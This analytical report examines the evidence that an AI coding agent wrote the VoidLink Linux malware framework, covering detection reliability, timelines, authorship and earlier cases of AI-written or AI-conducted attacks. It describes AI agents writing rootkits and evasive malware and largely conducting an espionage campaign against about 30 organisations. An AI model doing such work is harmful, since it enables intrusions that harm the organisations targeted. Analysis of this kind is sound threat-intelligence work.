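Sysdig had only malware samples, not the leaked documents, when it estimated a 70–80% probability that AI helped write VoidLink. The estimate is valuable because Check Point hadn't reported any AI involvement at the time.

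The later analyses were not blind in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code* dates Ontinue's analysis to 9 February, almost three weeks after Check Point's second report. Elastic Security Labs published its analysis in March and cited Check Point's conclusion. Analysts who expect to find AI are more likely to see it in an ambiguous comment.

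The table lists the main marks and an ordinary way in which a person could have left each of them.

| Mark | Reported by | How a person could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Debug messages in the same format in every module | Sysdig | All modules use one shared logging function |
| "John Doe" as a sample name in decoy responses | Sysdig | The programmer copied example code |
| "v3" on many components | Sysdig | The project has a naming rule |
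| Template-like responses that cover every possible field | Sysdig | The programmer copied a template from documentation |
| Startup steps with missing and repeated numbers | Ontinue | The programmer changed the steps without renumbering them |
| Rows of equals signs as dividers | Ontinue | Many programmers have this habit |
| Comments that explain obvious steps | Elastic | The programmer is a learner or copied a tutorial |
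| The same decorative section headings in every file | Elastic | The programmer uses a template |
| Fixes numbered by phase | Elastic | The programmer works from a numbered list |
| Notes on approaches tried and abandoned | Elastic | Programmers leave notes for themselves |

Sysdig's four signs are not fully independent. A programmer who likes templates might well produce three of them (uniform messages, uniform version labels and complete responses), so finding all three is weaker evidence than finding three unrelated signs would be.

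Sysdig considers "John Doe" typical of the examples that language models learn from, but people wrote many of those examples. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, said that placeholder names in malware often suggest the author didn't write the code. Kaye added that the author may have copied it by hand or got it from a model.

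The numbering of the startup steps is also weak evidence. The labels run up to "Phase 8", but there is no Phase 7 and two different functions are called Phase 5. Ontinue infers that a model wrote the steps in response to separate prompts, with nothing to keep the numbers consistent. A person who deletes one step and adds another can leave the same pattern. Sysdig treats perfect consistency as a sign of AI. Both companies may be right, since an agent can be consistent within one session and inconsistent across sessions. But an analyst who counts both consistency and inconsistency as signs of AI can attribute almost any program to it.

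Elastic's evidence is more persuasive. One file contains a comment explaining that a three-line loop performs decryption. Elastic argues that language models tend to explain everything, including code that an experienced kernel programmer wouldn't explain. A learner might write such a comment, but would be unlikely to write the difficult kernel code around it. The combination is harder to explain than either one alone, although somebody could have copied both from a tutorial. Elastic also found the same decorative headings in files for different kernel versions, which suggests that one model wrote or heavily revised them all.

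Analysts rarely see such comments, because compiling the code removes them. Log messages survive, and Kaye looks for ones with a uniform structure and good spelling. But she warns that not every program with these features comes from a model.

The three companies also relied on overlapping evidence, so their findings aren't three independent confirmations. Ontinue examined one of Sysdig's five samples, and the source code Elastic examined shares a comment with that sample.

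### How reliably can anyone recognise AI-written code?

Most research on detecting AI-written code has tested software that classifies short pieces of ordinary source code. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and lower for one that misses AI-written code or flags human-written code as AI-written.

In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million code samples from people and 43 language models. Detectors trained on the whole collection were nearly perfect on similar code. But a detector trained only on general-purpose software scored 0.99 on that kind of code and 0.54 on solutions to programming puzzles.

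Some of the same researchers later built a harder test, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), with two million samples in nine programming languages. On an evaluation that included unfamiliar languages and kinds of code, every detector they trained did worse than random guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they simply asked to reason step by step, scored only 0.62, against 0.46 for guessing. Changing the kind of code lowered scores more than changing the language. VoidLink would be unfamiliar in both ways, since *AICD Bench* includes neither Zig nor malware.

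Detectors have particular trouble with mixed authorship. When a model had rewritten or completed a person's code, the best detector in *AICD Bench* labelled the result entirely AI-written 58% of the time. This matters for VoidLink because the developer gave the agent some existing code, and a detector might miss a person's contribution if the agent rewrote it.

Detectors also often mistake human code for AI-written code. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a detector entered in a research contest. It scored 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the contest's test, which included new languages and kinds of code. On that test, it flagged 94% of the AI-written samples but also 24% of the human-written ones. Another entry, described in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026), scored 0.789, against 0.305 for a standard baseline.

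A probability like Sysdig's depends partly on how common AI-written programs are, as Chauhan and Nur's figures help to show. Their detector would flag 94 of 100 AI-written programs and 24 of 100 human-written ones. If half of all new programs were AI-written, a flagged program would have about an 80% chance of being AI-written. If only one in ten were, the detector would flag about nine of the ten AI-written programs in every 100 and about 22 of the 90 human-written ones, so the chance would be only about 30%.

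Sysdig doesn't explain how it reached 70–80%. The figure must depend partly on what share of malware developers Sysdig thought were already using AI, and nobody knew the real share in January 2026. The figure is best read as an experienced analyst's judgement.

One of the detector's mistakes was to classify a program by GPT-4 as human work. Chauhan and Nur blame the program's many explanatory comments, which resembled a human tutorial. Elastic treats the same style of comment as a sign of AI. A single example doesn't prove Elastic wrong, but it shows that such comments can also make AI code look human.

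Detectors also go out of date as models change. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, found that two earlier detectors labelled almost every sample as AI-written, including the human ones. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did much better when Djire just asked it who had written the code, scoring between 0.75 and 0.95. Its score fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when Djire told it to examine names, comments, the code's purpose and similar features first, so a checklist of plausible signs can evidently make detection worse. The test used only 18 programming problems and older code generators, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

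Human readers are often confident that they can recognise AI-generated work. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-assisted work, quotes one developer who says it takes about five minutes to see that a colleague's submission of one or two thousand lines is almost entirely AI-generated. Another described a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

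Malware analysts may do better than any of these detectors because they can spend days on a large program instead of classifying a short extract, but none of these studies tested them. Until somebody measures how often uniform log messages or tutorial-style comments occur in malware written without AI, these features can support a suspicion that AI wrote a program but can't confirm it.

### How much of VoidLink did AI write?

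The companies agree that AI helped, but describe its share differently.

| Company | What it examined | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig | Five malware samples | A skilled developer supplied the architecture and expertise, and used AI to speed up routine work |
| Check Point Research | Planning documents, TRAE files and source code | AI wrote VoidLink "almost entirely" |
| Ontinue | One malware sample | The developer relied heavily on an agent, with little human review |
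| Elastic Security Labs | The rootkit's source code, compiled modules and scripts | A person and a model worked together |

Check Point and Ontinue disagree partly because Check Point is mainly describing who produced the code, while Ontinue is describing who checked it. The log messages left in Ontinue's sample show only that nobody cleaned up the file, not how much testing the developer did.

Sysdig's account is the hardest to reconcile with the others. As evidence of the developer's expertise, Sysdig cited knowledge of how the kernel had changed over the years, features that reminded it of experienced attackers, and the choice of Zig. None of this rules out AI authorship. Models learn from public documentation and source code, which cover much of the kernel's history. The agent also drafted the plan that assigned Zig to one of the invented teams, so it is unclear whether the developer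 or the agent chose the language. Elastic later found signs of AI throughout the kernel code. Sysdig was probably right that AI had helped but underestimated how much.

Elastic says VoidLink is clearly not the work of a model alone. Part of its evidence is the many successive versions of one eBPF program, but an agent with a test machine could also have produced those while debugging. The server addresses in the scripts are better evidence of a person, because somebody had to set up or choose those machines.

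Check Point makes the boldest claim, that AI wrote VoidLink "almost entirely", though it also uses "predominantly" in the same article. "Almost entirely" is probably right about the code. Check Point had the source code, the rules the code followed and the TRAE files, and no other company had all three. But the claim is true only if little of the developer's starting code survived, and Check Point hasn't published a comparison of the old and new code.

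The phrase goes too far if it means that AI also conceived VoidLink, because the contents of the developer's architecture file are still unknown.

### Was AI's role really invisible?

In March 2026, Check Point Research wrote that AI's involvement in VoidLink "was invisible until it was exposed by an unrelated OPSEC failure", a security lapse by the developer. It added that analysing the malware had not revealed how the developer made it.

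Sysdig's earlier finding contradicts this as a general statement, because Sysdig reached it from the malware alone. But Sysdig left a 20–30% chance that AI had played no part, and it couldn't identify the tool or the planning method. So it is fair to say that without the leak, AI help would have remained a well-founded suspicion, and its extent would probably have stayed hidden.

Sysdig also benefited from the developer's carelessness. One of its samples still had debug symbols, and another contained the rootkit's source code, including comments. The developer could easily have removed both, along with the wordy log messages, which would have left Sysdig with much less evidence. Analysts therefore may not recognise AI's part in malware by a more careful developer.

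Check Point advises analysts to assume that AI was involved in any new malware, even when they see no sign of it. This assumption is sensible for a company deciding how quickly it must be ready for new threats, but it is a poor starting point for working out who or what wrote a particular program. An analyst who already assumes AI was involved will tend to treat details such as neat log messages as support for that assumption.

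## Did one person build it in under a week?

VoidLink's developer very probably had a working implant by 4 December 2025, a week after the date on the earliest plan. It is less certain that the work began with that plan. The simplest reading of the evidence is that one person built VoidLink, but nobody has published proof.

### How firm are the dates?

The claim that VoidLink took under a week to build depends on two leaked documents. Check Point Research found a development plan timestamped 27 November and a test report timestamped 4 December. According to the test report, VoidLink was functional by then and had more than 88,000 lines of code.

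The table lists these dates alongside others relevant to VoidLink's age. The September date comes from Cisco Talos, the 16 January entry from Sysdig, and the rest from Check Point.

| Date | Event | Time from the earliest plan |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First victims linked to VoidLink | At least 58 days before |
| 27 November | Earliest plan | – |
| 4 December | Test report; a compiled copy is already on VirusTotal | 7 days after |
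| 13 January 2026 | Most components are close to completion | 47 days after |
| 16 January | Analysis of a rootkit that combines a kernel module and eBPF | 50 days after |

The week's end date is more certain than its start date, because VirusTotal records when each file is uploaded and the developer could not have altered that record. Check Point Research published the digital fingerprints of its samples, so other researchers can look up the upload dates themselves.

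The start date depends on a single timestamp. Check Point doesn't say whether it comes from the file's properties or from a date written in the text. Copying a file can change its date, and language models sometimes get the date wrong when they draft a document. Even a correct timestamp shows only when the agent wrote this plan. The developer already had a file describing the architecture and some starting code, and how long those took is unknown. Check Point Research's claim that one person took VoidLink "from concept to a working, evolving reality" in less than a week leaves out whatever work went into the concept.

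"Under a week" is also slightly too short for the published dates, which are exactly seven days apart, so "about a week" is safer. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the timestamps showed six days of work. The first working implant may have come a day before the test report, but Check Point hasn't published a document with that date. Its March digest gives both "under a week" and "one week after development began".

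### What do 88,000 lines of code measure?

Writing 88,000 lines in seven days means about 12,600 lines a day, or nearly nine a minute around the clock. Over Rath's six days, it would be about 14,700 a day. Nobody could type a working program that fast, but an agent can easily produce that much text. If a line of code takes ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model writes 50 tokens a second, both rough but realistic figures, it would need about 42 minutes to write 12,600 lines. That leaves most of the day for planning, testing and corrections.

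If the agent wrote 88,000 lines in a week, it averaged about 12,500 lines a day. A programmer who checked 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, would need about 25 hours to read one day's output. The developer therefore could not have read all the code closely, which supports the view that they mostly tested what the malware did.

The figure is hard to interpret because Check Point doesn't say what the count includes. Some counting tools leave out blank lines and comments, and a programmer may or may not include tests, borrowed libraries and starting code. The choice of files can change the total greatly. The data dump that Elastic Security Labs analysed contained three copies of a header file that a tool generates from the kernel. Such a file often has more than 100,000 lines, so the test report's total presumably excludes these copies.

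Repetition also inflates line counts. The developer kept about ten versions of the eBPF program that hides connections from ss, and each one adds to the total if the count covers the whole project folder. Any code shared by the ordinary and "stealth" versions of a plugin is counted twice. The wordy log messages that Ontinue found also add lines but don't help the operator.

The hardest parts of a program may be short. Three of the kernel modules in Elastic's dump, written for different kernels, total 2,791 lines, or about 3% of 88,000. An experienced programmer might spend weeks getting such a module to run without crashing the machine, and might write several times as many lines for a control panel in the same period. The 88,000 lines show that VoidLink was already a large project on 4 December, but not how much of it worked or how long a person would have needed to write it.

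### A working implant is not a finished framework

Press accounts often merge three milestones, although the evidence for each is different.

| Milestone | When VoidLink reached it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A first working implant | By about 4 December | The test report and the copy on VirusTotal |
| 88,000 lines of code | By 4 December | The test report alone |
| A finished framework | Not by 13 January | Samples that still had unfinished parts |

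HackingPassion, a security blog, wrote that one developer had built "88,000 lines of advanced malware in six days". Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal* quotes Check Point's "less than a week" but also says, without explanation, that development took "just four weeks". Four weeks from the earliest plan would end on Christmas Day, when Check Point was still monitoring the server.

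Besides an implant, an operator needs a C2 server, a control panel and plugins. Check Point Research watched the project grow from what looked like a functional development build into a broad framework as the developer added components and set up C2 servers. By 13 January, the server and panel worked and most other components were nearly ready, but the mesh mode was still incomplete. Nobody has published a completion date for VoidLink, and the developer may never have finished it.

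The early version was more than a bare implant, however. Check Point says its research began with the copy uploaded by 4 December, and Rath recalled that the first file he analysed already had a plugin system and several rootkits. That is a remarkable amount to build in a week if the project began on 27 November, so it may have begun earlier.

In January, Check Point wrote that the work seemed to have taken "a dramatically shorter timeframe" than the planned 30 weeks. But in its March digest, it described a 30-week effort by three teams that "was executed in under a week". This can't be right if the 30 weeks covered the whole framework, because Check Point's first report described parts that were still unfinished almost seven weeks after the plan.

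### The plans for 20 and 30 weeks

Dividing the planned time by the actual time is not a reliable way to measure how much the agent sped up the work, because the result depends on which plan is used. Doing 30 weeks of work in one week would mean that the agent made the developer 30 times as fast, or 90 times as fast if one person replaced three teams. The earliest plan allowed only 20 weeks, which would reduce those figures to 20 and 60.

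None of these figures is a reliable measure, because an AI model wrote both plans and no human team tried to follow them. The model may have imitated the schedules of ordinary companies, where people hold meetings, take holidays and wait for each other's work. It may also have filled the plan with two-week sprints without estimating how long each task would take. The total may have risen from 20 to more than 30 weeks because the project gained features, but Check Point doesn't say what the extra weeks were for.

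Cisco Talos estimates that a small team would struggle to build VoidLink in around two months without AI. That estimate at least comes from people, and they have followed similar frameworks since 2022, so it carries some weight, but it is still an opinion. Talos calls the two months the "reported" development time and probably took the figure from Check Point's dates, since the earliest plan and Check Point's second report are 54 days apart.

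### Did VoidLink exist before November?

Several details suggest that VoidLink is older than the plan. One is the starting code that the developer gave the agent. If Check Point Research is right that the agent completely rewrote this code, few of VoidLink's 88,000 lines come from it. But even discarded code can save time, because its author has already learned which ideas work.

The version labels are harder to interpret. The first file Rath found had a core labeled version 3.0, and 33 of the 35 plugins in Check Point's list have "v3" in their names. Sysdig counts these labels as a sign of AI. But it also found "v3" in the name of the plugin interface, so the number may refer to the interface and not to VoidLink as a whole.

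The list includes a simple plugin called "hello_plugin" and another called "hello_plugin_v3" that collects almost the same facts about the infected machine. The developer apparently had at least one plugin before the "v3" label came into use. This doesn't show that the project began before November, though, because an agent can go through three versions of an interface in a few days.

The same problem arises with the rootkit. Elastic identified four or more generations of it, but the files have no published dates. Four generations of kernel code would normally suggest many months of work. However, the rootkit that Sysdig described on 16 January already used an eBPF program to hide connections from ss, which Elastic considers the most important change in the third generation. The developer had therefore reached roughly that stage within 50 days of the earliest plan. That would be very fast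 for someone writing kernel code by hand, but an agent can draft a new module in minutes, which leaves plenty of time for testing. The generations are consistent with a start in late November, although they don't rule out an earlier one.

The victims that Cisco Talos dates to September are much stronger evidence, if the unconfirmed dates are right. The Hacker News took them to mean that work on VoidLink may have begun much earlier than Check Point thought.

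Talos reconciles the two timelines by saying that the September victims were attacked with version 1.0 and that the leaked plans describe version 2.0. Check Point's article doesn't give a version number for the plans, so Talos presumably got the number from the pictures of the documents. If Talos is right, version 1.0 might be the starting code.

Two details don't fit this explanation well. Check Point describes the starting code as a thin skeleton, but malware that intruders had already used against several organisations should have been more substantial. Check Point may have underestimated the code, or the developer may have given the agent only part of it. The first file also contains the number 3.0, which matches neither version. Programmers often number the parts of a large program separately, so the core could be at 3.0 while the framework was at 2.0, but neither company has addressed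 the mismatch.

If Talos is right, the two months can describe only version 2.0, because September to January is at least three months. The week in November would also be less surprising, because the developer would have known from version 1.0 which design worked and which functions the operators used. Rebuilding a familiar program is easier than writing a new one. The work would still have been fast, but the fair comparison would be with a human team rewriting its own product.

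Analysts could settle most of this by comparing a dated copy of version 1.0 with the December builds to see how much of the design and code remained. Talos doesn't describe such a copy, and no company has published a comparison.

### One developer or several?

Check Point Research said in January that a single developer "likely" built VoidLink, and in March it stated this as fact. Its main reason is that the three teams in the plan were invented. This removes the best evidence for a large group, but it doesn't show how many people instructed the agent. Two friends or a small company could have worked from the same plan.

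Rath mentioned a MacBook to Cybersecurity Today. If all the files came from it, that would be evidence that one person built VoidLink, but Rath didn't say how Check Point knew about the MacBook or whether the company had ruled out other machines.

The code's consistent style is weaker evidence of a single author than it once would have been. Programmers name things and arrange code differently, and analysts sometimes use these habits to tell authors apart. An agent that follows written coding rules hides these differences, however many people direct it. In the abstract of his conference talk, Rath asks how attribution can work once coding styles and languages become interchangeable. The speed of the work doesn't show that one person did it either, since several people with agents could have worked at least as fast.

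The evidence for several developers is no stronger. Cisco Talos still describes development as split into teams, but it may have taken this from the same plans that misled Check Point. Sysdig found swapped command numbers in the rootkit's controls. Two programmers could have caused this, but so could one person who had the agent write the two parts in separate sessions. The control panel has accounts for several users, but this shows only that the developer expected several operators. Elastic refers to "developers" but also repeats Check Point's claim of a single developer, so the plural is probably just a convention.

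One developer is still the simplest explanation, because nothing published so far requires a second. Check Point was right to call this "likely" in January, and it hasn't explained why it later dropped the word.

Better evidence may exist. If the developer saved the work in Git, its history would show when each change was made and from which account. A single account that was active only during one person's waking hours, and never in two places at once, would be good evidence of one author. The full conversation with the agent would also help, as would login records from the server or from TRAE. Debug information might help too, because it often includes the location of the source files, which on a Mac usually contains the user's account name. Many VoidLink builds contained debug symbols, so Check Point may already have such a name.

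Check Point has published none of this, and it says it doesn't have the full conversation. Even complete records would identify only accounts, which several people can share. To be sure nobody else was involved, investigators would probably have to identify the developer and examine their messages and computers.

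## Was VoidLink the first case of its kind?

VoidLink is probably the first publicly documented case of AI writing nearly all of a large, capable malware framework. The claim has to be that narrow because AI had already written ransomware for a criminal with little skill, and at least one expert developer had relied on it heavily. Check Point's original wording is consistent with most of this, but several later versions of the claim are not.

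### What Check Point claimed

In its report of 20 January 2026, Check Point Research called VoidLink "the first evidently documented case" of a new era of AI-generated malware. It called the framework "truly advanced" and said that AI had written it "almost entirely", with one person "likely" directing the work. Removing any of these qualifiers would overstate the claim.

The awkward phrase "evidently documented" seems to mean that Check Point has evidence of how the developer made the malware, since the same report calls VoidLink the "first evidence based case". Without this qualifier, Check Point would be claiming that nobody had done the same thing in secret, which it couldn't know.

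The claim would be false without the words "truly advanced", because Check Point had reported AI-assisted ransomware a year earlier. But Check Point doesn't define "advanced", and few of VoidLink's techniques are new, so a reader who takes the word to mean technically novel could reject the claim.

The phrase "almost entirely" distinguishes VoidLink from malware whose developers used AI for only part of the code. The phrase is probably accurate for VoidLink's code, though not necessarily for its design. Other descriptions are more modest. The security company S2W, in *VoidLink: Sophisticated Linux Malware Built by AI* (2026), credits AI with "the majority" of the code and says the developer led the planning. Check Point's own company blog says AI "largely" generated VoidLink and calls it "one of the first known examples". The Hacker News also called it "one of the first instances".

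The word "likely" matters less to whether VoidLink was first, because the answer would be the same if two people had directed the agent. But Check Point hasn't proved that only one person did, so omitting "likely" would overstate the evidence.

Reports soon began to omit the qualifiers. CTech called VoidLink "the first documented case of advanced malware developed using AI", a description that would cover any advanced malware whose developer had asked a chatbot for help. In March, Check Point Research also dropped "almost entirely" and added that the malware was ready to deploy, although its first report had described unfinished parts.

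### Writing malware, working inside it and conducting an attack

Attackers can use AI to write malware, make malware that connects to a model, or have an agent carry out the attack. A case can be the first of one kind without being the first of the others.

Suppose somebody attacks the online shop with malware that an AI model wrote before the break-in. On the shop's server, the malware runs like any other program and doesn't need to contact a model, so nothing in the shop's network traffic shows that AI was involved.

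Malware with AI inside it sends requests to a model while running and acts on the answers, for example by running commands the model has just written. The commands can differ each time, which makes them harder to recognise. But the requests have to be stored in the program, where analysts can find them, and the malware usually stops working properly if it can't reach the model.

When AI conducts the attack, an agent scans the shop's servers, chooses a flaw to exploit, tries stolen passwords and sorts through the data. A person may do no more than pick the target and approve the main steps. The attack may use ordinary malware or none.

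VoidLink is AI-written malware. None of the companies that analysed it reports a language model in the implant, and Cisco Talos saw no sign that the operators used AI in their intrusions. Check Point Research acknowledges that VoidLink is "not a fully AI-orchestrated attack", and nothing published shows AI conducting even part of an attack with it.

Press coverage sometimes mixed up these uses. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* describes an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic had reported two months earlier as "a similar situation" to VoidLink. AI did most of the work in both cases, but the spies' agent broke into networks, mainly with existing tools, while VoidLink's agent built a new tool for people to use.

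The uses could eventually merge. Cisco Talos expects implants that request a tool from the C2 server, where an agent would research and write it while the operator kept exploring the network. Talos thinks this would be fairly easy to add to VoidLink, whose server already builds modules on demand. It may be harder than Talos suggests, because VoidLink's server compiles existing code, while the agent would have to write new code that worked on a victim's machine without much testing.

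### The cases before VoidLink

The table compares VoidLink with six cases from 2025, using the month of each company's report.

| Case | Who was behind it | AI's role | How capable it was | Evidence of AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware, January 2025 | An inexperienced author, probably in Algeria | Helped write the malware | It worked, but the code was clumsy | Comments in the code and the group's own statements |
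| Ransomware kits, August 2025 | A UK-based seller with limited skills | Wrote the malware | Good enough to sell | Anthropic's records |
| Windows malware, August 2025 | A Russian-speaking developer with real expertise | Wrote much of the malware | Good at evasion and possibly in use | Anthropic's records and uploads to VirusTotal |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | University researchers | Worked inside the malware | A laboratory prototype | The program's requests to a model |
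| PROMPTSTEAL, November 2025 | APT28, a group backed by the Russian government | Worked inside the malware | Simple, but used against Ukraine | The program's requests to a model |
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Conducted most of the attack | A handful of successful break-ins | Anthropic's records |
| VoidLink, January 2026 | Probably one capable developer | Wrote the malware | Broad and well engineered, but unfinished | Leaked plans and source code |

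FunkSec, a ransomware group that encrypts victims' files and demands payment, is the only earlier case Check Point named in its January 2026 report. The group claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024, the most of any ransomware group that month, according to Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025). Check Point suspected the real number was lower and found that some of the stolen data came from older leaks. The group's ransomware was repetitive, calling its main encryption routine from five places where typical ransomware would need only one.

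The evidence that AI helped FunkSec is fairly thin. The code had comments in perfect English, while the group's members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The group also linked its ransomware to AI, but Check Point Research thought the group had probably given an agent the source code and posted the output, which would not show that AI wrote the code. At the time, Check Point said only that AI assistance was likely, but its VoidLink report a year later used FunkSec as an example of "solid evidence" of AI-generated malware.

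Anthropic published a better-supported case in August 2025. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK-based seller who had advertised on criminal forums since at least January and charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware products. The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. Yet the products had several ways of avoiding security software, and the $800 kit included a web console and command-and-control tools.

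AI may have done as large a share of the work on this ransomware as on VoidLink. The words "almost entirely" therefore don't rule out the UK seller's ransomware as an earlier case, and Check Point's claim that VoidLink was first depends on the words "truly advanced". That distinction is probably fair, since VoidLink has many more functions and its kernel rootkits are difficult to build. But Anthropic also describes the ransomware's evasion as advanced, and nobody has published a direct comparison of the two.

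The closest rival to VoidLink appears on a single page of the same Anthropic report. A Russian-speaking developer knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The malware posed as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading software, took screenshots and stole data. The developer refined it through repeated exchanges with Claude, much as VoidLink's developer seems to have done with the rootkit.

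Check Point Research also called VoidLink the first evidence-based case to show the danger of AI "in the hands of more capable malware developers", but Anthropic had described a capable developer using AI in this way five months earlier. Anthropic's case does not undermine Check Point's narrower claim, because Anthropic says the developer "relied heavily" on AI, which is weaker than "almost entirely", and describes a data stealer, not a framework with dozens of plugins.

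Anthropic's evidence is more direct than Check Point's. Anthropic could see what Claude wrote, and samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. No company has published a link this direct between a model's output and VoidLink. But outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's records, while Check Point published some of the leaked material.

### Malware that calls a model

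Malware described as the first of its kind may never have been used in an attack. The security company ESET (2025) found PromptLock on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used a freely available OpenAI model to write scripts as it ran, then used the scripts to search, copy and encrypt files. ESET had not seen it in an attack and thought it might be a proof of concept.

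The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University's engineering school, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program doesn't work outside a laboratory. ESET corrected its account but kept the word "first". That may still be accurate, but it describes a university experiment, not an advance by criminals.

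Attackers were already using related ideas by then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with new AI features, three of which Google had observed in real operations. One of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, queries a language model for commands that collect information about a computer and copy its documents, then runs them unchecked. APT28's use of it against Ukraine was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. A more ambitious program, PROMPTFLUX, uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection, but it was still in testing and couldn't compromise a network.

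AI's role is easier to verify in PROMPTSTEAL than in VoidLink, because any analyst with a copy of PROMPTSTEAL can read the requests it sends to a language model. But PROMPTSTEAL is much less impressive. A programmer could have written the commands that the model generates into the malware in advance, and it would have worked without a model.

### Attacks that an agent conducts

In the espionage campaign, AI did most of the attacking but built little malware, which is almost the reverse of VoidLink. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding flaws, testing stolen credentials and sorting data. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scanning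 to exploiting a flaw.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and most of the code they wrote themselves connected these tools to Claude. They had to check Claude's results because it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

AI had already written malware for real attacks before VoidLink, though only as a small part of a larger operation. Anthropic had earlier described a criminal who used Claude Code in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The agent helped the criminal break into networks and decide what to steal, and it also wrote disguised versions of an existing tool to get past Windows' built-in virus scanner.

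### Why security companies find so many firsts

ESET, Google, Anthropic and Check Point each announced a first within about five months. Their claims don't contradict each other because each company defined its category narrowly. ESET claimed the first ransomware with AI inside it, Google the first malware that queried a model in a live operation, and Anthropic the first attack that AI largely carried out. Almost any case can be called a first if the category is narrow enough, and doing so attracts more attention to it.

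Check Point sells security products, so it had a commercial reason to want that attention. However, Sysdig, Ontinue and Elastic Security Labs also found signs of AI help in the material they examined. These companies benefit from concern about AI-written malware too, but they had little to gain from supporting a rival's claim that VoidLink was the first of its kind.

They confirmed AI's part in writing VoidLink, but not that VoidLink came first, because none of them looked for earlier frameworks that AI might have written.

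### Why the first documented case may not be the first

Researchers can document a case like VoidLink only if they find the malware and learn how the developer made it. Check Point learned this because the developer left a server open. Check Point asks how many other sophisticated frameworks AI may have built without leaving such traces.

Suppose that each skilled developer who builds a malware framework with AI has a one-in-20 chance of revealing that they used it. On average, 19 such frameworks would go unnoticed before researchers could document one, and the chance that the first one documented was also the first built would be only 5%. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but the real chance is probably low, because most developers don't publish their plans by mistake.

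The same effect could make AI-written malware look more like the work of novices than it is. Inexperienced developers are probably more careless, and so easier to catch. A FunkSec member, for example, posted screenshots that revealed a location in Algeria and left them up after an associate pointed out the mistake. In March, Check Point Research similarly said that the most capable developers leave far fewer traces on criminal forums. Skilled developers may therefore have been using AI for some time before VoidLink, even though most known cases involved people with little skill.

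AI companies can find cases that security companies miss, because they can see how people use their models even when a developer leaks nothing. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking developer with an automated tool that analyses conversations with Claude. But each company sees only how its own models are used, and it may publish a case long after the activity began. The UK seller had been active for at least seven months before Anthropic's report, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted as early as December 2025. So a framework older than VoidLink could still be reported.

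However, coding agents that could handle such a large project came into wide use only during 2025, which limits how many earlier frameworks there could be. Other developers had perhaps a year to build one before VoidLink, so it was probably among the first of its kind, even if somebody else had quietly built one a few months earlier.

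## What does VoidLink show about how much AI helps a lone attacker?

VoidLink is good evidence that a developer with a coding agent, probably working alone, can build malware that experts take for a team's work. It is much weaker evidence of how much the agent helped, because nobody knows what the same developer could have done without it.

### Two kinds of uplift

AI can make a skilled attacker faster, or let an unskilled attacker do something they otherwise couldn't. Suppose two people each want a tool that searches the online shop's server for passwords. One has written such tools before and would need three days to write this one by hand, but only an hour with an agent. The other can't program and gets the tool only because the agent writes it.

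If AI mainly speeds up experts, about as many people as before can carry out serious attacks, but each can attack more often. If it mainly helps beginners, many more people can carry out serious attacks.

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes two malware developers who used Claude. Claude seems to have helped the UK-based ransomware seller do work they couldn't have done alone, while it mostly saved the Russian-speaking Windows expert time. Anthropic's records of how they used Claude made it easier to judge what each could do unaided. Check Point has no comparable records for VoidLink's developer.

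### Who reads VoidLink which way

Check Point Research treats VoidLink mainly as a case of AI making a skilled developer faster. It wrote that AI can "materially amplify both the speed and the scale" of what capable developers produce. Sysdig had already reached a similar view from the malware alone.

Check Point also expects AI to normalize complex attacks that only well-resourced groups could mount before, which would be a bigger change than saving time. A lone developer, however skilled, would probably never start a project planned for three teams over 30 weeks, so a large enough speedup can give even an expert new abilities.

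Elastic Security Labs gives more weight to how AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. It argues that operators with "moderate Linux knowledge" can now produce kernel rootkits by working back and forth with a model, which once required years of kernel experience. Ontinue infers that VoidLink's code had minimal human review, which would support this view, since a developer who doesn't read the code doesn't have to understand it.

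These views are closer than they sound, because even Elastic is describing somebody who understands how a rootkit works but couldn't write one from scratch, rather than a beginner. VoidLink's developer may have known a lot about malware but little about the kernel. If so, the agent saved the developer time on the implant and supplied the kernel knowledge needed for the rootkit.

ByteDance, whose software the developer used, doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the case.

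### What the developer had to know

The rootkit is the best test of Elastic's view because it is the most specialised part of VoidLink. To hide a connection from ss, the developer had to know that administrators use ss as well as netstat. They also had to run ss after each attempt and tell the model when the connection still showed or the machine had crashed. A competent Linux administrator could do this. The model could supply the harder knowledge, such as how the kernel arranges its reply to ss.

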